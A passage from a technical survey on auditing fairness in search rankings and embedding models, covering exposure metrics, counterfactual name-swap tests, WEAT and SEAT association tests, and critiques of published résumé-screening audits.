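| A B B B B A B A A A | 0.99 (A lower) | 0.25 (A lower) | 0.20 |

The third order is the fairest by exposure, because first place gets about as much exposure as two middle places combined. Strict alternation is the fairest by NDKL. If a recruiter calls only the top five candidates, group A fares exactly as badly in the third order as group B does in the first.

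The third order can also fail the counterfactual test. Suppose its scores run from 0.80 down to 0.71 in steps of 0.01, and a name typical of group B adds 0.035. If the auditor gives the B driver in second place a name typical of group A, his score drops from 0.79 to 0.755 and he falls to fifth. Every driver's score depends on the driver's name, even though the two groups' exposure is almost equal. A ranking can therefore pass either the equal-exposure test or the counterfactual test while failing the other.

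Group averages can also hide unfairness within a group. The first of the ten drivers receives 22% of all the attention and the last 6%, although each deserves 10%. No single order can remove this difference. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, therefore add up attention and relevance over a series of rankings and require the same ratio for every person:

$$\frac{\sum_t a_i^t}{\sum_t r_i^t}=\frac{\sum_t a_j^t}{\sum_t r_j^t}\quad\text{for all } i,j$$

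where *a* is the attention a person received in ranking *t* and *r* is their relevance to that search. A driver in tenth place today could come first in a later search. This suits a staffing agency with many similar orders, but the sums don't distinguish one kind of search from another. A driver might get his missing attention in searches for warehouse staff, where it does him little good.

To avoid this problem, Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, measure exposure separately for each query. Documents of equal relevance should receive equal exposure on average if the same query is run many times. The loss is the squared distance from that target:

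$$\ell=\sum_d(\varepsilon_d-\varepsilon_d^{*})^2$$

ε is a document's expected exposure under the system, and ε\* is its target, the exposure it would receive if the system chose at random among all the ideal orders. When several documents are equally relevant, a search engine that always shows the same order can't give each one its target exposure. For the ten drivers, the target is 0.45 each. Any fixed order has a loss of 0.43, and reshuffling them for every search has a loss of zero. Diaz and colleagues also measure how much exposure goes to relevant documents, since shuffling the whole database would share attention equally but make the search useless.

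The loss measures fairness between individuals regardless of their groups, so it is 0.43 whether As and Bs alternate or all the As come first. To measure fairness between groups, an auditor must add up the expected exposure within each group, as Fang and colleagues do in their survey.

All these measures rely on an estimate of where people look. The usual formula uses only an item's position in the ranking, but *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that visually distinctive items attract more attention than their position predicts. A badge or a large photo might therefore make the calculated exposure wrong.

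### Judging the results from the searcher's side

The recruiter has no reason to complain about any order of the ten drivers. They are all equally suitable, so every order gets a perfect score for result quality. Fairness to searchers needs its own criterion, which is usually equal average quality for each group *g* of searchers:

$$\frac{1}{|Q_g|}\sum_{q\in Q_g}\mathrm{NDCG}(q)=\text{the same value for every } g$$

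*Q*_g is the set of queries from the group. NDCG is the sum of the results' relevance, discounted by rank, divided by the highest possible sum. If a query has only one relevant document, NDCG is 1 when that document ranks first and 0.5 when it ranks third. Researchers can instead use another quality measure, such as whether the searcher found a correct answer.

A gap between two groups' averages may arise partly because one group asks harder questions, not only because the system serves it worse. If older people ask about rarer illnesses, for example, the database may have fewer good answers for them. Comparing matched questions, such as the pairs that Tang and colleagues wrote in two dialects, avoids this problem. The averages matter as well as the gap, because a system could close the gap by giving worse results to the group it had served better.

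An audit that covers fairness to both individual searchers and groups has to measure each separately, because measures of inequality between individuals cannot replace a comparison of groups. In *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), no measure of individual fairness consistently ranked the tested recommenders in the same order as any measure of group fairness.

The content of the results can be unfair even when every searcher gets the same list. For queries that favour neither of two groups or views, an auditor can check whether the results are balanced:

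$$\text{balance}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{n_A(q)-n_B(q)}{k}$$

where *n*_A and *n*_B count the documents in the top *k* that lean towards A and B. Zero means an even split over the whole set of queries. If the ten-item list contained articles instead of drivers, its top five would score (4 − 1)/5, or 0.6. Opposite leanings on different queries can cancel out, so an auditor should look at the spread as well as the average.

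Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, apply the same idea to the answers of RAG systems. Each of their gender questions offers a man and a woman who both fit the stated occupation, so over many questions the system should choose men and women about equally often. They stress that this target comes from the design of the questions and is not a general rule. They report refusals separately because a chatbot that declines every question would have a balance of zero without helping anyone.

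An even split may be the wrong target for other reasons. Singh and Joachims suggest that someone who searches for pictures of a "CEO" may expect roughly the true proportion of women among chief executives, which is not half. Fang and colleagues report a critique of "algorithmic bothsidesism", the assumption that politics runs along a single line from left to right and that both ends deserve equal exposure. Auditors therefore need to state and justify the balance they are testing for.

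### Hard cases

**Identity can be relevant to the query.** Someone searching for symptoms of ovarian cancer needs pages about people with ovaries. If an auditor changes "women" to "men" throughout a leaflet on the disease, the leaflet becomes less useful and should rank lower. A model that ranked both versions equally would pass the counterfactual test but give worse search results.

Cartier van Dissel and colleagues adopt a definition of fairness under which group membership should not "unjustifiably" influence a ranking. In their example, a list of people by height will justifiably place more men near the top. The auditor has to decide what is justified, and it is best to do so before seeing any results. The counterfactual test then uses only queries for which a signal of group membership should make no difference. The other queries can serve as a separate check that the model still understands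 them.

Relevance often depends on a more specific fact about a person than their identity. Ovarian cancer can affect anyone with ovaries, including some men and non-binary people, so a leaflet about it should still rank well if it avoids the word "women".

**Relevance labels may be biased.** Proportional exposure assumes that people deserve exposure in proportion to their relevance, so an error in the relevance labels changes how fair a ranking appears. Suppose biased recruiters rated the A drivers at 0.80 on average and the equally good B drivers at 0.51. The B drivers would then "deserve" 64% as much exposure as the A drivers. They receive 63%, so the ranking would count as almost perfectly fair.

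Singh and Joachims acknowledge this problem. They note that the men's small advantage in their job example could arise because 3% of employers are biased against women, and they don't try to correct for it. Biega and colleagues use the system's relevance scores as a stand-in for worth, and suggest equal attention for everyone when those scores are suspect and nobody can correct them. At ManpowerGroup, where the training data came from past hiring, an audit of proportional exposure would need an independent measure of suitability, such as ratings by several assessors who can't see names.

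With trustworthy ratings, an auditor can also test whether the system makes more mistakes about one group. Under a pairwise criterion described by Fang and colleagues, the system should rank a better B candidate above a worse A candidate as often as it ranks a better A candidate above a worse B candidate. Exposure alone can't show whether mistakes differ by group because, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) observes, it depends only on group membership and not on actual skill.

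**Nobody may know which group a person belongs to.** Most candidates never state their ethnicity, and companies often guess it from names with a classifier. Counting the guesses can give the wrong share even when the classifier is fairly accurate. Take a page of 100 candidates, of whom 20 are from group B. If the classifier recognizes 80% of group B but also assigns 10% of group A to it, the count is 16 + 8 = 24. A standard correction uses the two rates to recover the true share:

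$$\frac{0.24-0.10}{0.80-0.10}=0.20$$

Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* why this correction can still fail in a search engine. The error rates come from a general sample, but the retriever selects profiles that match the query, and the classifier may make different errors on those. They therefore run the same query on a second pool of people whose groups are known, and estimate the error rates from the results. In their tests, this method estimated fairness more accurately than earlier ones. It works with more than two groups, but still needs a pool of people who have disclosed their group.

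A classifier that sorts names into male and female miscounts every non-binary candidate. No correction can recover the missing category, so non-binary candidates will not appear as a group in the final report. Where candidates agree to it, it is better to let them describe their own gender, using an open list of categories with "not stated" as a separate category. The counterfactual test needs no labels, but its pairs usually contrast only masculine and feminine wording, as those of Jouanneau and colleagues do. An auditor can add a version with "they" or another form that non-binary candidates use.

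**Equal selection rates by gender and by race can hide unequal rates for combinations of the two.** Suppose a database holds ten Black men, ten Black women, ten white men and ten white women. The system selects eight of the Black men, eight of the white women and two from each of the other groups. Men and women then have the same selection rate, and so do Black and white candidates, so the impact ratio is 1 for both gender and race. Yet a Black woman is only a quarter as likely to be selected as a Black man.

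Geyik and colleagues treat each combination of attributes, such as each pairing of gender and age group, as its own group. But two genders, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 combinations, which can't all appear in a top ten. Many will also be too small for a meaningful test on one search, so an auditor has to pool results from many searches or choose in advance the combinations most at risk.

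### Equal treatment or equal outcomes

People choose different criteria partly because they disagree about what fairness requires. One view is that a system is fair if it treats identical documents alike, and the counterfactual test expresses this view most directly. The other is that a fair system must also correct unequal outcomes between groups. Fang and colleagues connect this disagreement to two assumptions about data: "what you see is what you get", meaning that qualifications on paper reflect real differences, and "we are all equal", meaning that differences between groups come only from biased observation.

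The best argument for equal treatment is about fairness to individuals. If the agency moves a B driver up to correct a total, some A driver moves down because of his group, though he did nothing to cause the imbalance. Zehlike and colleagues, who designed such a correction, measure its effect on individuals by how much better qualified a person is than someone the system has placed above them. Equal treatment also doesn't require deciding the right share for each group. When swapping names changes a rank, the auditor knows that the name caused the change.

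The argument for correcting outcomes is that documents reflect unequal opportunities as well as ability. Zehlike and colleagues give the example of Black pilots who get fewer chances to fly and so have fewer flying hours on their résumés. A system that gives the same score to pilots with the same hours will keep ranking these pilots lower. Rankings can then increase the disadvantage, because a small difference in score can produce a large difference in attention, and the people who get the attention also get the next job and more experience. The example of the drivers with career gaps shows that this can happen even when a system doesn't use names.

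Part of the disagreement is about whether months out of work predict how well someone drives, which an employer can check against performance records. If they don't, a defender of equal treatment should object to the drivers' ranking too, because it treats equally able people differently. If they do, the remaining disagreement is about whether a search system should make up for disadvantages that arose before anyone searched, and evidence can't settle that.

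The two aims also conflict directly. A re-ranker that guarantees group B a minimum share has to use group membership, so changing a candidate's recorded group can change their rank, and the re-ranker fails the counterfactual test by design. An auditor can separate the two issues by swapping group signals and comparing the retriever's scores before any deliberate correction, then measuring group outcomes in the final list. If swapping a signal that is irrelevant to the job causes a large rank shift, that is a fault on either view of fairness. An outcome gap without such a shift is a reason to check which features cause it and whether they matter for the job.

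The best criterion for a given system depends on what people can lose by it:

| Type of system | Main criterion | What to check alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate search with a fixed shortlist | Counterfactual invariance at the cut-off, and the impact ratio | Proxies such as career gaps |
| One vacancy with a small pool of applicants | Minimum-share test with draws from the actual pool | Combined results from many vacancies |
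| Job platform monitored over many searches | NDKL, with skew for each group | Whether the target reflects the qualified candidates |
| Marketplace where the same people appear in many searches | Exposure in proportion to merit, or equal exposure if merit scores are suspect | Exposure within each kind of job |
| Health or general information search | Equal result quality on matched queries | The quality each group receives, as well as the gap |
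| Search on occupations or politics with neutral queries | Balanced content against a stated target | The spread between queries |
| Chatbot that answers from retrieved documents | Equal answer quality, or balance on neutral questions | Refusals, and the documents retrieved |

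## Testing the embeddings on their own

An auditor can look for bias in an embedding model without running a search. The simplest test encodes a few lists of words or sentences, such as job titles and gendered words, and checks which ones lie closer together. It needs no database, queries or relevance ratings. But it only measures associations between vectors, whereas candidates lose interviews because they are ranked low. The test's value therefore depends on how well the associations predict the ranks.

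### Associations between words

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They modelled it on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair concepts such as "flower" and "pleasant", and used cosine similarity in place of reaction time. WEAT takes two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*. The association of a word *w* with the attributes is

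$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

and the effect size is

$$d=\frac{\bar{s}_X-\bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}$$

The numerator is the average association of the words in *X* minus the average for *Y*, and σ is the standard deviation of the associations across both sets.

Suppose *X* contains "driver" and "mechanic", *Y* contains "nurse" and "receptionist", *A* is a list of male words and *B* a list of female words. With made-up similarities:

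| Target word | Mean cosine with male words | Mean cosine with female words | Association *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| driver | 0.44 | 0.39 | +0.05 |
| mechanic | 0.43 | 0.40 | +0.03 |
| nurse | 0.38 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| receptionist | 0.40 | 0.43 | −0.03 |

The average association is 0.04 for *X* and −0.045 for *Y*, a difference of 0.085. The standard deviation of the four associations is 0.044, so *d* is 1.92. The highest possible value is 2, which occurs when all the words within each set have the same association.

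The effect size measures how cleanly the two sets separate, regardless of how far apart they are. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2023) gives an example in which multiplying all four associations by ten leaves the effect size unchanged. In a search, a score difference of 0.85 would matter far more than one of 0.085, so an auditor should report the raw difference too.

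The p-value comes from a permutation test. The auditor pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the original one. Four words allow only six splits, so *p* can't fall below 1/6 here, even with *d* close to its maximum. Two lists of eight words allow 12,870 splits. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used lists of that size to compare male and female first names by their closeness to career and family words. They found an effect size of 1.81 in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. They point out that the "subjects" of such a test are words, not people.

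### From words to sentences

Retrievers encode whole texts, and *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapts WEAT from words to sentences. Its Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each word into plain sentences such as "This is Katie." and applies WEAT's formula to the sentence vectors. The paper tests seven models. On the career test, the effect size was 1.74 for averaged GloVe vectors and 0.08 for BERT.

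BERT showed few signs of this bias, but its results were erratic. Its p-value was 0.00001 on a test that compared maths with the arts and 0.14 on one that compared science with the arts, though the two tests should have given similar results. Another test compared how close men's and women's names were to words about competence. BERT's effect size was −0.81 for single words, 0.39 in plain sentences, and 1.17 in sentences that described each person as an engineer. May and colleagues conclude that SEAT can detect bias but can't rule it out.

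An auditor can avoid artificial sentences by encoding real or realistic documents. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) used 40 synthetic job advertisements as targets. Half contained words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half contained words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". In two recent models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding, the competitive advertisements were more closely associated with male words, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. But the competitive set also had job titles such as "Regional Director", while the supportive set had titles such as "Patient Care Coordinator", so some of the association may come from the occupations.

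### How much depends on the words chosen

An audit can reach opposite conclusions about a model's gender bias depending on which pair of gendered words it uses. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (2024), an early comparison of commercial and open models by Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, measured whether nine models placed job titles closer to "woman" or "man", and closer to "girl" or "boy". Most models placed "nurse" closer to the female words. But Cohere's model placed "cleaner", "accountant" and "lawyer" closer to "girl" than to "boy", and closer to "man" than to "woman".

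Meta's Llama 2 placed every job on the list closer to the female words, including "construction worker". WEAT would not detect a uniform shift like this, because it compares jobs with one another. If every job moved 0.1 closer to the female words, *d* would stay the same, but in a search the shift could give one group an advantage for every job.

Rakivnenko and colleagues also concluded that some models were much more biased than others, because the differences ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5 in one model and only from −0.02 to 0.02 in another. These ranges don't justify that conclusion, because models also differ in how widely their cosines vary in general.

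### Why raw cosines aren't comparable

Many embedding models place their vectors in a narrow region of the space instead of spreading them evenly in all directions, a property called anisotropy. Even unrelated texts can then have a high cosine similarity, because all the vectors share a large common component. For example, (0.9, 0.44) and (0.9, −0.44) have a cosine of about 0.61. Mean-centring subtracts the average vector, here (0.9, 0), which leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1.

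The common component can make cosines look high without affecting a ranking. If **μ** is the average document vector and all vectors have length 1, then

$$\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}=\mathbf{q}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}+\mathbf{q}\cdot(\mathbf{d}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

The term **q** · **μ** is the same for every document, so it shifts every score by the same amount. A model with cosines around 0.8 and another with cosines around 0.4 could return the same list.

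### An audit of six models for recruitment

Yadav (2026) ran into this problem in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* when auditing six multilingual embedding models of a kind used to match candidates with jobs. Two were general-purpose models, LaBSE and E5-Base. The other four were further-trained versions of E5, two based on E5-Base and two on the larger E5-Large. One version of each size was trained to tell relevant from irrelevant pairs of texts (binary training), and the other to reproduce the output of a "teacher" model (distillation).

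The audit used two public datasets. Bias-in-Bios contains real biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions and as male or female, and Yadav used 99,000 of them. To score a model, Yadav averaged the cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies within each profession, then averaged the results across professions. Yadav took a higher score to mean less bias. StereoSet contains sentences with stereotypical and anti-stereotypical completions. Its score was the average difference between how similar the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical completions were to the context, so a positive score indicates a bias toward stereotypes.

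In an early version of the analysis, Yadav pooled all the pairs of one male and one female biography and compared two models with a standard significance test. The models' average cosines differed by only 0.0046, but *p* was practically zero. The test treated up to 290 million pairs as independent observations, although each biography appeared in thousands of them. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, for example, there are a million pairs but only 2,000 biographies, and replacing one woman's biography changes 1,000 pairs.

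Yadav's corrected comparison gives each model one score per profession and compares two models over the 28 professions. It uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 28 differences by size and checks whether positive or negative ones dominate. To see how uncertain a single profession's score was, Yadav used a bootstrap: draw men and women at random from the data, with replacement, recalculate the score, and repeat many times. This is quick because, for vectors of length 1, the average over all pairs equals the product of the two average vectors:

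$$\frac{1}{n_m n_f}\sum_{i,j}\mathbf{m}_i\cdot\mathbf{f}_j=\bar{\mathbf{m}}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{f}}$$

| Model | Bias-in-Bios score | Change from E5-Base (95% interval) | StereoSet score for professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Base | 0.776 | – | 0.0018 |
| E5-Base, binary | 0.764 | −0.012 (−0.028 to 0.002) | −0.0002 |
| E5-Base, distilled | 0.599 | −0.177 (−0.187 to −0.167) | 0.0129 |
| E5-Large, binary | 0.719 | −0.057 (−0.080 to −0.035) | −0.0015 |
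| E5-Large, distilled | 0.585 | −0.191 (−0.202 to −0.181) | 0.0066 |
| LaBSE | 0.383 | – | 0.0037 |

Both distilled models scored lower than E5-Base in all 28 professions, which gives the smallest p-value the test allows, about 7 in a billion. For the binary version of E5-Base, *p* was 0.22. The rows for E5-Large are harder to interpret because Yadav didn't test that model without further training, so the effects of training and size can't be separated.

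The result for distillation looks overwhelming, but it did not hold up when Yadav mean-centred the vectors or removed the main directions in which they varied. The difference became unstable and in some cases reversed. One likely reason is that the score has no baseline. It would also fall if training moved all biographies further apart, including men's from other men's. The distance between the average male and female vectors takes this into account:

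$$\|\bar{\mathbf{m}}-\bar{\mathbf{f}}\|^2=\|\bar{\mathbf{m}}\|^2+\|\bar{\mathbf{f}}\|^2-2\,\bar{\mathbf{m}}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{f}}$$

If the first two terms fall along with the third, the gap between men and women may not have grown. Even a real gap could partly reflect differences in content, for example if male and female physicians in the data tend to have different specialties.

Yadav therefore relies on results from StereoSet, where both distilled models preferred stereotypical completions about professions. This support is limited because Yadav tested each score against zero but didn't test whether the distilled models differed from E5-Base. On race, E5-Base had a significant stereotyped preference of 0.0094, while its distilled version scored almost zero. The audit is a reason to check distilled models carefully, but it doesn't establish that distillation makes them more biased.

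### Statistical rules for any audit

The mistake with pooled pairs is just as easy to make in an audit of rankings. If an auditor swaps the names in 200 profiles and ranks each profile for 50 job orders, she gets 10,000 rank shifts, but they aren't independent. For a 95% confidence interval, she should resample the profiles and the orders separately, recalculate the average rank shift each time, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If all the profiles use the same ten pairs of names, she should resample the names too, so that the interval reflects how much the result depends on those particular names.

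Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak argue that WEAT can make the evidence for bias look stronger than it is. It averages each word's cosines and treats the averages as the data, which hides how much the individual cosines vary. They recommend comparing stereotyped words with neutral ones and using a hierarchical model, which keeps the individual cosines and records which word each one belongs to. When they did both, they found that differences between the word groups were usually small and that the short word lists commonly used in these tests rarely gave strong evidence of systematic bias.

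Cosine scores are best compared within a single model. A drop from 0.78 to 0.60 between models may only mean that they use different scales. Ranks are comparable between models if the documents and queries are the same. Score differences are easier to compare after dividing them by the standard deviation of each model's scores for the same query. To claim that one model is more biased than another, an auditor has to test the difference between them, because it isn't enough that one result is significant and the other isn't.

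**The p-values need correcting for the number of tests.** Yadav ran 24 tests on StereoSet, one for each model and category, at the 5% level. If there were no bias and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 71%. The Holm-Bonferroni method, which May and colleagues used, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/24, or 0.0021, the next with 0.05/23, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The profession result for the distilled E5-Base (*p* = 0.0004) passes, but the one for the distilled E5-Large (*p* = 0.016) doesn't. A non-significant result may just mean there was too little data. StereoSet's religion category, for instance, has only 79 items.

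With enough data, a difference too small to change any candidate's rank can have a very low p-value. A ranking audit should therefore report the effect size beside the p-value, along with how far candidates move in the ranking and whether they cross the cut-off.

### Do association scores predict rankings?

Most of the evidence comes from systems that don't rank anything. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, raised and lowered the bias in word vectors. Each time, they measured the vectors' WEAT score and the bias of a system that used them to detect hate speech or to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Across hundreds of trained models, they found no reliable correlation between the two measurements. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reports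 moderate to high correlations for some measures when the word lists match the bias in the application, but little or no correlation for others.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found a similar gap in eight language models. When forced to guess, seven of them linked elite Chilean surnames with high status significantly more often than common surnames. Yet changing the surname on otherwise identical applications barely affected the models' scores for jobs, university places or legal aid. The correlation between a model's surname associations and the surname's effect on its decisions was only 0.20, although eight models are too few for a precise estimate.

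These results may not carry over to dense retrievers. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained another model on the vectors, and that model could have learned to ignore an association or to rely on it. A language model can also link a surname with wealth when asked, yet give the same score when the surname is removed. A dense retriever ranks by cosine similarity, so associations in its embeddings should affect the rankings more directly.

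*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval with three models that embed images and text in the same space. One experiment measured whether each photo of a face lay closer to pleasant or unpleasant words, then retrieved the 500 words nearest the photo and averaged how pleasant they were. Across four experiments of this kind, the average correlations between the two measures ranged from 0.78 to 0.91.

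This is the best evidence that associations carry over into search results, but much of the correlation is built in, because both measures use cosines from the same model. Ghate and colleagues also compared individual photos and texts within each model, so they did not test whether models with higher association scores produce more biased rankings, which someone choosing between models needs to know. Yadav didn't measure rankings, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi ran WEAT on different models from the ones they tested for hiring behaviour.

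An association test that compares only male with female words can also miss a bias against both, like the one Chen and colleagues found in document scores. *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* (2024) gives a small retrieval example in which neutral passages ranked above both male and female ones for a neutral query, so a short list of results would have left out the gendered passages.

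An auditor can make the test more informative by replacing the word lists with texts from the system. If **q** is a real job order, *A* a set of profiles with men's names and *B* the same profiles with women's names, then *s*(**q**, *A*, *B*) equals the average score change from swapping the names. The same score change can move a candidate down a few places or more than a hundred, so the auditor still has to rank the candidates against their competitors to find out how many places they lose because of the association.

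## Testing how job candidates are ranked

An auditor ranks the same candidate twice, under different names, to see how many places the candidate drops when only the name changes. Economists tested employers in a similar way long before software ranked résumés. In a correspondence study, researchers send employers fictitious applications that are equally good but suggest applicants from different social groups, and compare the replies. Yashwant and colleagues trace the design to a 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which résumés with distinctively white names got substantially more callbacks than otherwise identical résumés with distinctively Black names.

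A test of a search system compares candidates' ranks instead of callbacks from employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies this design to language models that score applications, using 24,024 pairs of Black and white applicants for 6,006 real job postings. An auditor can repeat a software test every time the model changes, which would be impractical with human employers.

### How to run the test

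1. Collect profiles and job orders from the kinds of work the system handles, and remove the identity signals the profiles already contain. Include some candidates who don't suit the job. Yashwant and colleagues point out that a system could otherwise pass by raising the score of everyone from a certain group, qualified or not.
2. Write the counterfactual pairs, using many names for each group, since any single name has associations of its own. Write a control version as well, with a change that should make no difference, such as a second name from the same group.
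3. Process every version exactly as the live system would, including any rewriting or filtering.
4. Rank the original among its competitors for a job order. Then replace it with the altered version, leave every competitor as it was, and rank again.
5. Repeat this for all profiles and job orders. Record how far each profile moves, in which direction, and whether it enters or leaves the top *k*. Compare these figures with the ones for the control versions.

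The choice of competitors in step 4 affects what the results mean. For example, if the auditor changed everyone's name at once, a penalty that applied equally to all the new names would not change the ranking. Published audits differ a good deal in the competitors they use.

### Wilson and Caliskan's audit of three models

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three open embedding models: E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. All three derive from the language model Mistral-7B, and SFR is a further-trained version of E5-Mistral, so they are not three independent cases.

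The audit used 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including accountants, designers and secondary school teachers. Wilson and Caliskan put a name at the top of each résumé. The surname was always Williams, and about 48% of people in the US with that surname are Black and 46% are white. They used 120 first names: 20 for Black women, 20 for Black men and 40 each for white women and white men. The main experiments used half of the white names, and a separate check used the other half.

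Wilson and Caliskan compared each job description with the résumés from the same occupation, averaging the cosine similarity over ten wordings of the search instruction. A trial without names suggested that the method could work as a first screening, because résumés from the right occupation scored 0.044 higher on average than résumés from other occupations. For each job description, they then selected the 10% of named résumés with the highest scores. A chi-square test determined whether the groups' shares of the selected résumés differed by more than chance would explain. With three models and nine occupations, each comparison has 27 tests:

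| Comparison | First group did better | Second group did better | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| White and Black names, equally common | 22.2% | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37% |
| White men and white women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
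| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Black men did worst overall. They did worse than white men in all 27 tests and worse than Black women in 18. Comparing candidates only by race or only by gender would not have shown how much worse Black men did than Black women.

Two figures in the first row don't correspond to a whole number of tests. While 85.1% is 23 of 27, 8.6% would be 2.3 tests and 6.3% would be 1.7. The appendix doesn't explain them. Wilson and Caliskan write that Black names did better only with E5-Mistral, and only for secondary school teachers and a mixed category of managers. That suggests Black names did better in two tests, or 7.4%, and two more showed no significant difference.

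The gender results are harder to reconcile. Among Black names, women's names did better in 18 tests and men's in 4. Among white names, women's did better in 7 and men's in 5. Yet when Wilson and Caliskan combined the races, men's names did better in 14 tests and women's in only 3. Since every group had the same number of names, one would expect the combined result to favour women too. Wilson and Caliskan attribute the gender differences mainly to Black women's advantage over Black men, but that can't explain an overall advantage for men. The finding that these models favour men's names is therefore less reliable than it appears.

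Résumé length also affected the results. When Wilson and Caliskan cut each résumé to a name and a job title, the share of gender tests with a significant difference rose from 63% to 85%, and the whole increase favoured women. Black names also did better in a third of the race tests. An audit that uses shortened profiles may therefore misjudge both the direction and the size of a bias.

### When the names are equally common

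In their main experiments, Wilson and Caliskan matched Black men's names with white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in Dolma, an open text collection of 3.1 trillion tokens. This is roughly the ratio of white to Black people in the US population. They used Dolma because Mistral's training text is not public.

They then repeated the race tests with white names about as frequent as the Black men's names, and the result reversed. Black names did better in 14 of the 27 tests and white names in six.

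The audit therefore shows that names affect who gets selected, and that an auditor's choice of names can determine which group comes out ahead. It doesn't show that these models generally prefer white names. The 2024 paper reports both the 85.1% figure and the reversal, but *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), a summary for the Brookings Institution, repeats the figure without mentioning the reversal.

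Name frequency can't be the whole explanation either. According to the counts in the appendix, the median first name occurs about 0.5 million times for Black women, 1.8 million times for Black men and 10 million times for each group of white names in the main experiments. Yet Black women did better than Black men, even though their names were less common. White women also had a smaller advantage over Black women than white men had over Black men, even though white women's names were 20 times as common as Black women's and white men's were only about 6 times as common as Black men's.

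The same counts show that the second set of names is not fully matched. Its white names have a median count of 1.8 million, so Black women's names are still much rarer. Many counts also include uses of a word other than as a first name, as with "May", "Hope", "Grant", "Kenya" and "Virginia".

Whether to match names by frequency depends on what the audit is measuring. To test whether a model reacts to the racial association of a name, an auditor should compare names that are equally common and, as An and Rudinger's results suggest, split into the same number of tokens. Otherwise, rarity could cause a difference in ranking.

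To find out whether Black candidates would fare worse in a real search, the auditor needs names as they occur among real applicants, including any difference between groups in how common the names are. If candidates lose interviews because their names are rare, and rare names are more typical of one group, that group loses more interviews. Wilson and Caliskan's main experiments were meant to approximate this situation, but they do so only roughly, because a population 5.5 times as large might have 5.5 times as many different names, each no more common than before. Drawing names at random from each group's applicants would be better, since common names would then appear more often in the test.

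### What a percentage of tests measures

The 85.1% is a share of tests, so it doesn't measure how much more often the models selected white candidates. The samples were also so large that even a tiny gap could be significant. For accountants, 133 résumés with 80 names each make 10,640 entries, and the top 10% for each of 99 job descriptions add up to about 105,000 selections. If a test treats these selections as independent, a split of 50.3% to 49.7% is significant at the 5% level. The impact ratio would be 0.99, which few people would call discrimination. The real gaps may have been much larger.

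The Brookings summary makes this mistake when it states that résumés with Black men's names "were selected only 14.8% of the time" compared with those of Black women. In the original paper, 14.8% is the share of tests in which Black men's names did significantly better. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses this audit's data and starts with how severe the consequences are, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to use such a model.

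The pool of competitors was also unusual, because each résumé competed with 79 copies of itself under other names. For teachers, 20 résumés produced 1,600 entries, of which the top 160 counted as selected. If the content of the résumés had mattered far more than the names, those 160 would have been all 80 versions of each of the two best résumés, and every group would have tied. The method can detect a preference, but it doesn't measure how many places a candidate would lose because of their name in a pool of different people.

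Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, applied the same chi-square measure to four commercial embedding models, two from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral. When they tested each job posting separately, the groups' shares differed significantly in 3.7% of cases on average. When they pooled the seven postings for each occupation, the figure rose to 30.7%. They attribute the increase mainly to the larger samples, not to a change in who was selected.

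### Would any other name have done the same?

Seshadri and colleagues also measured how often a résumé drops out of the top *n* when its name changes, which they call exclusion:

$$\text{exclusion}_n=\frac{\text{résumés in the top } n \text{ that fall out after the change}}{\text{résumés in the top } n}$$

The study used 525 synthetic résumés generated from real ones, 1,175 résumés from a public collection, and 100 first names for each of four groups. Changing the names on the synthetic résumés to suggest a different race or gender pushed 46% of the top five off the list, averaged over the four models. This figure alone is not enough to show severe discrimination.

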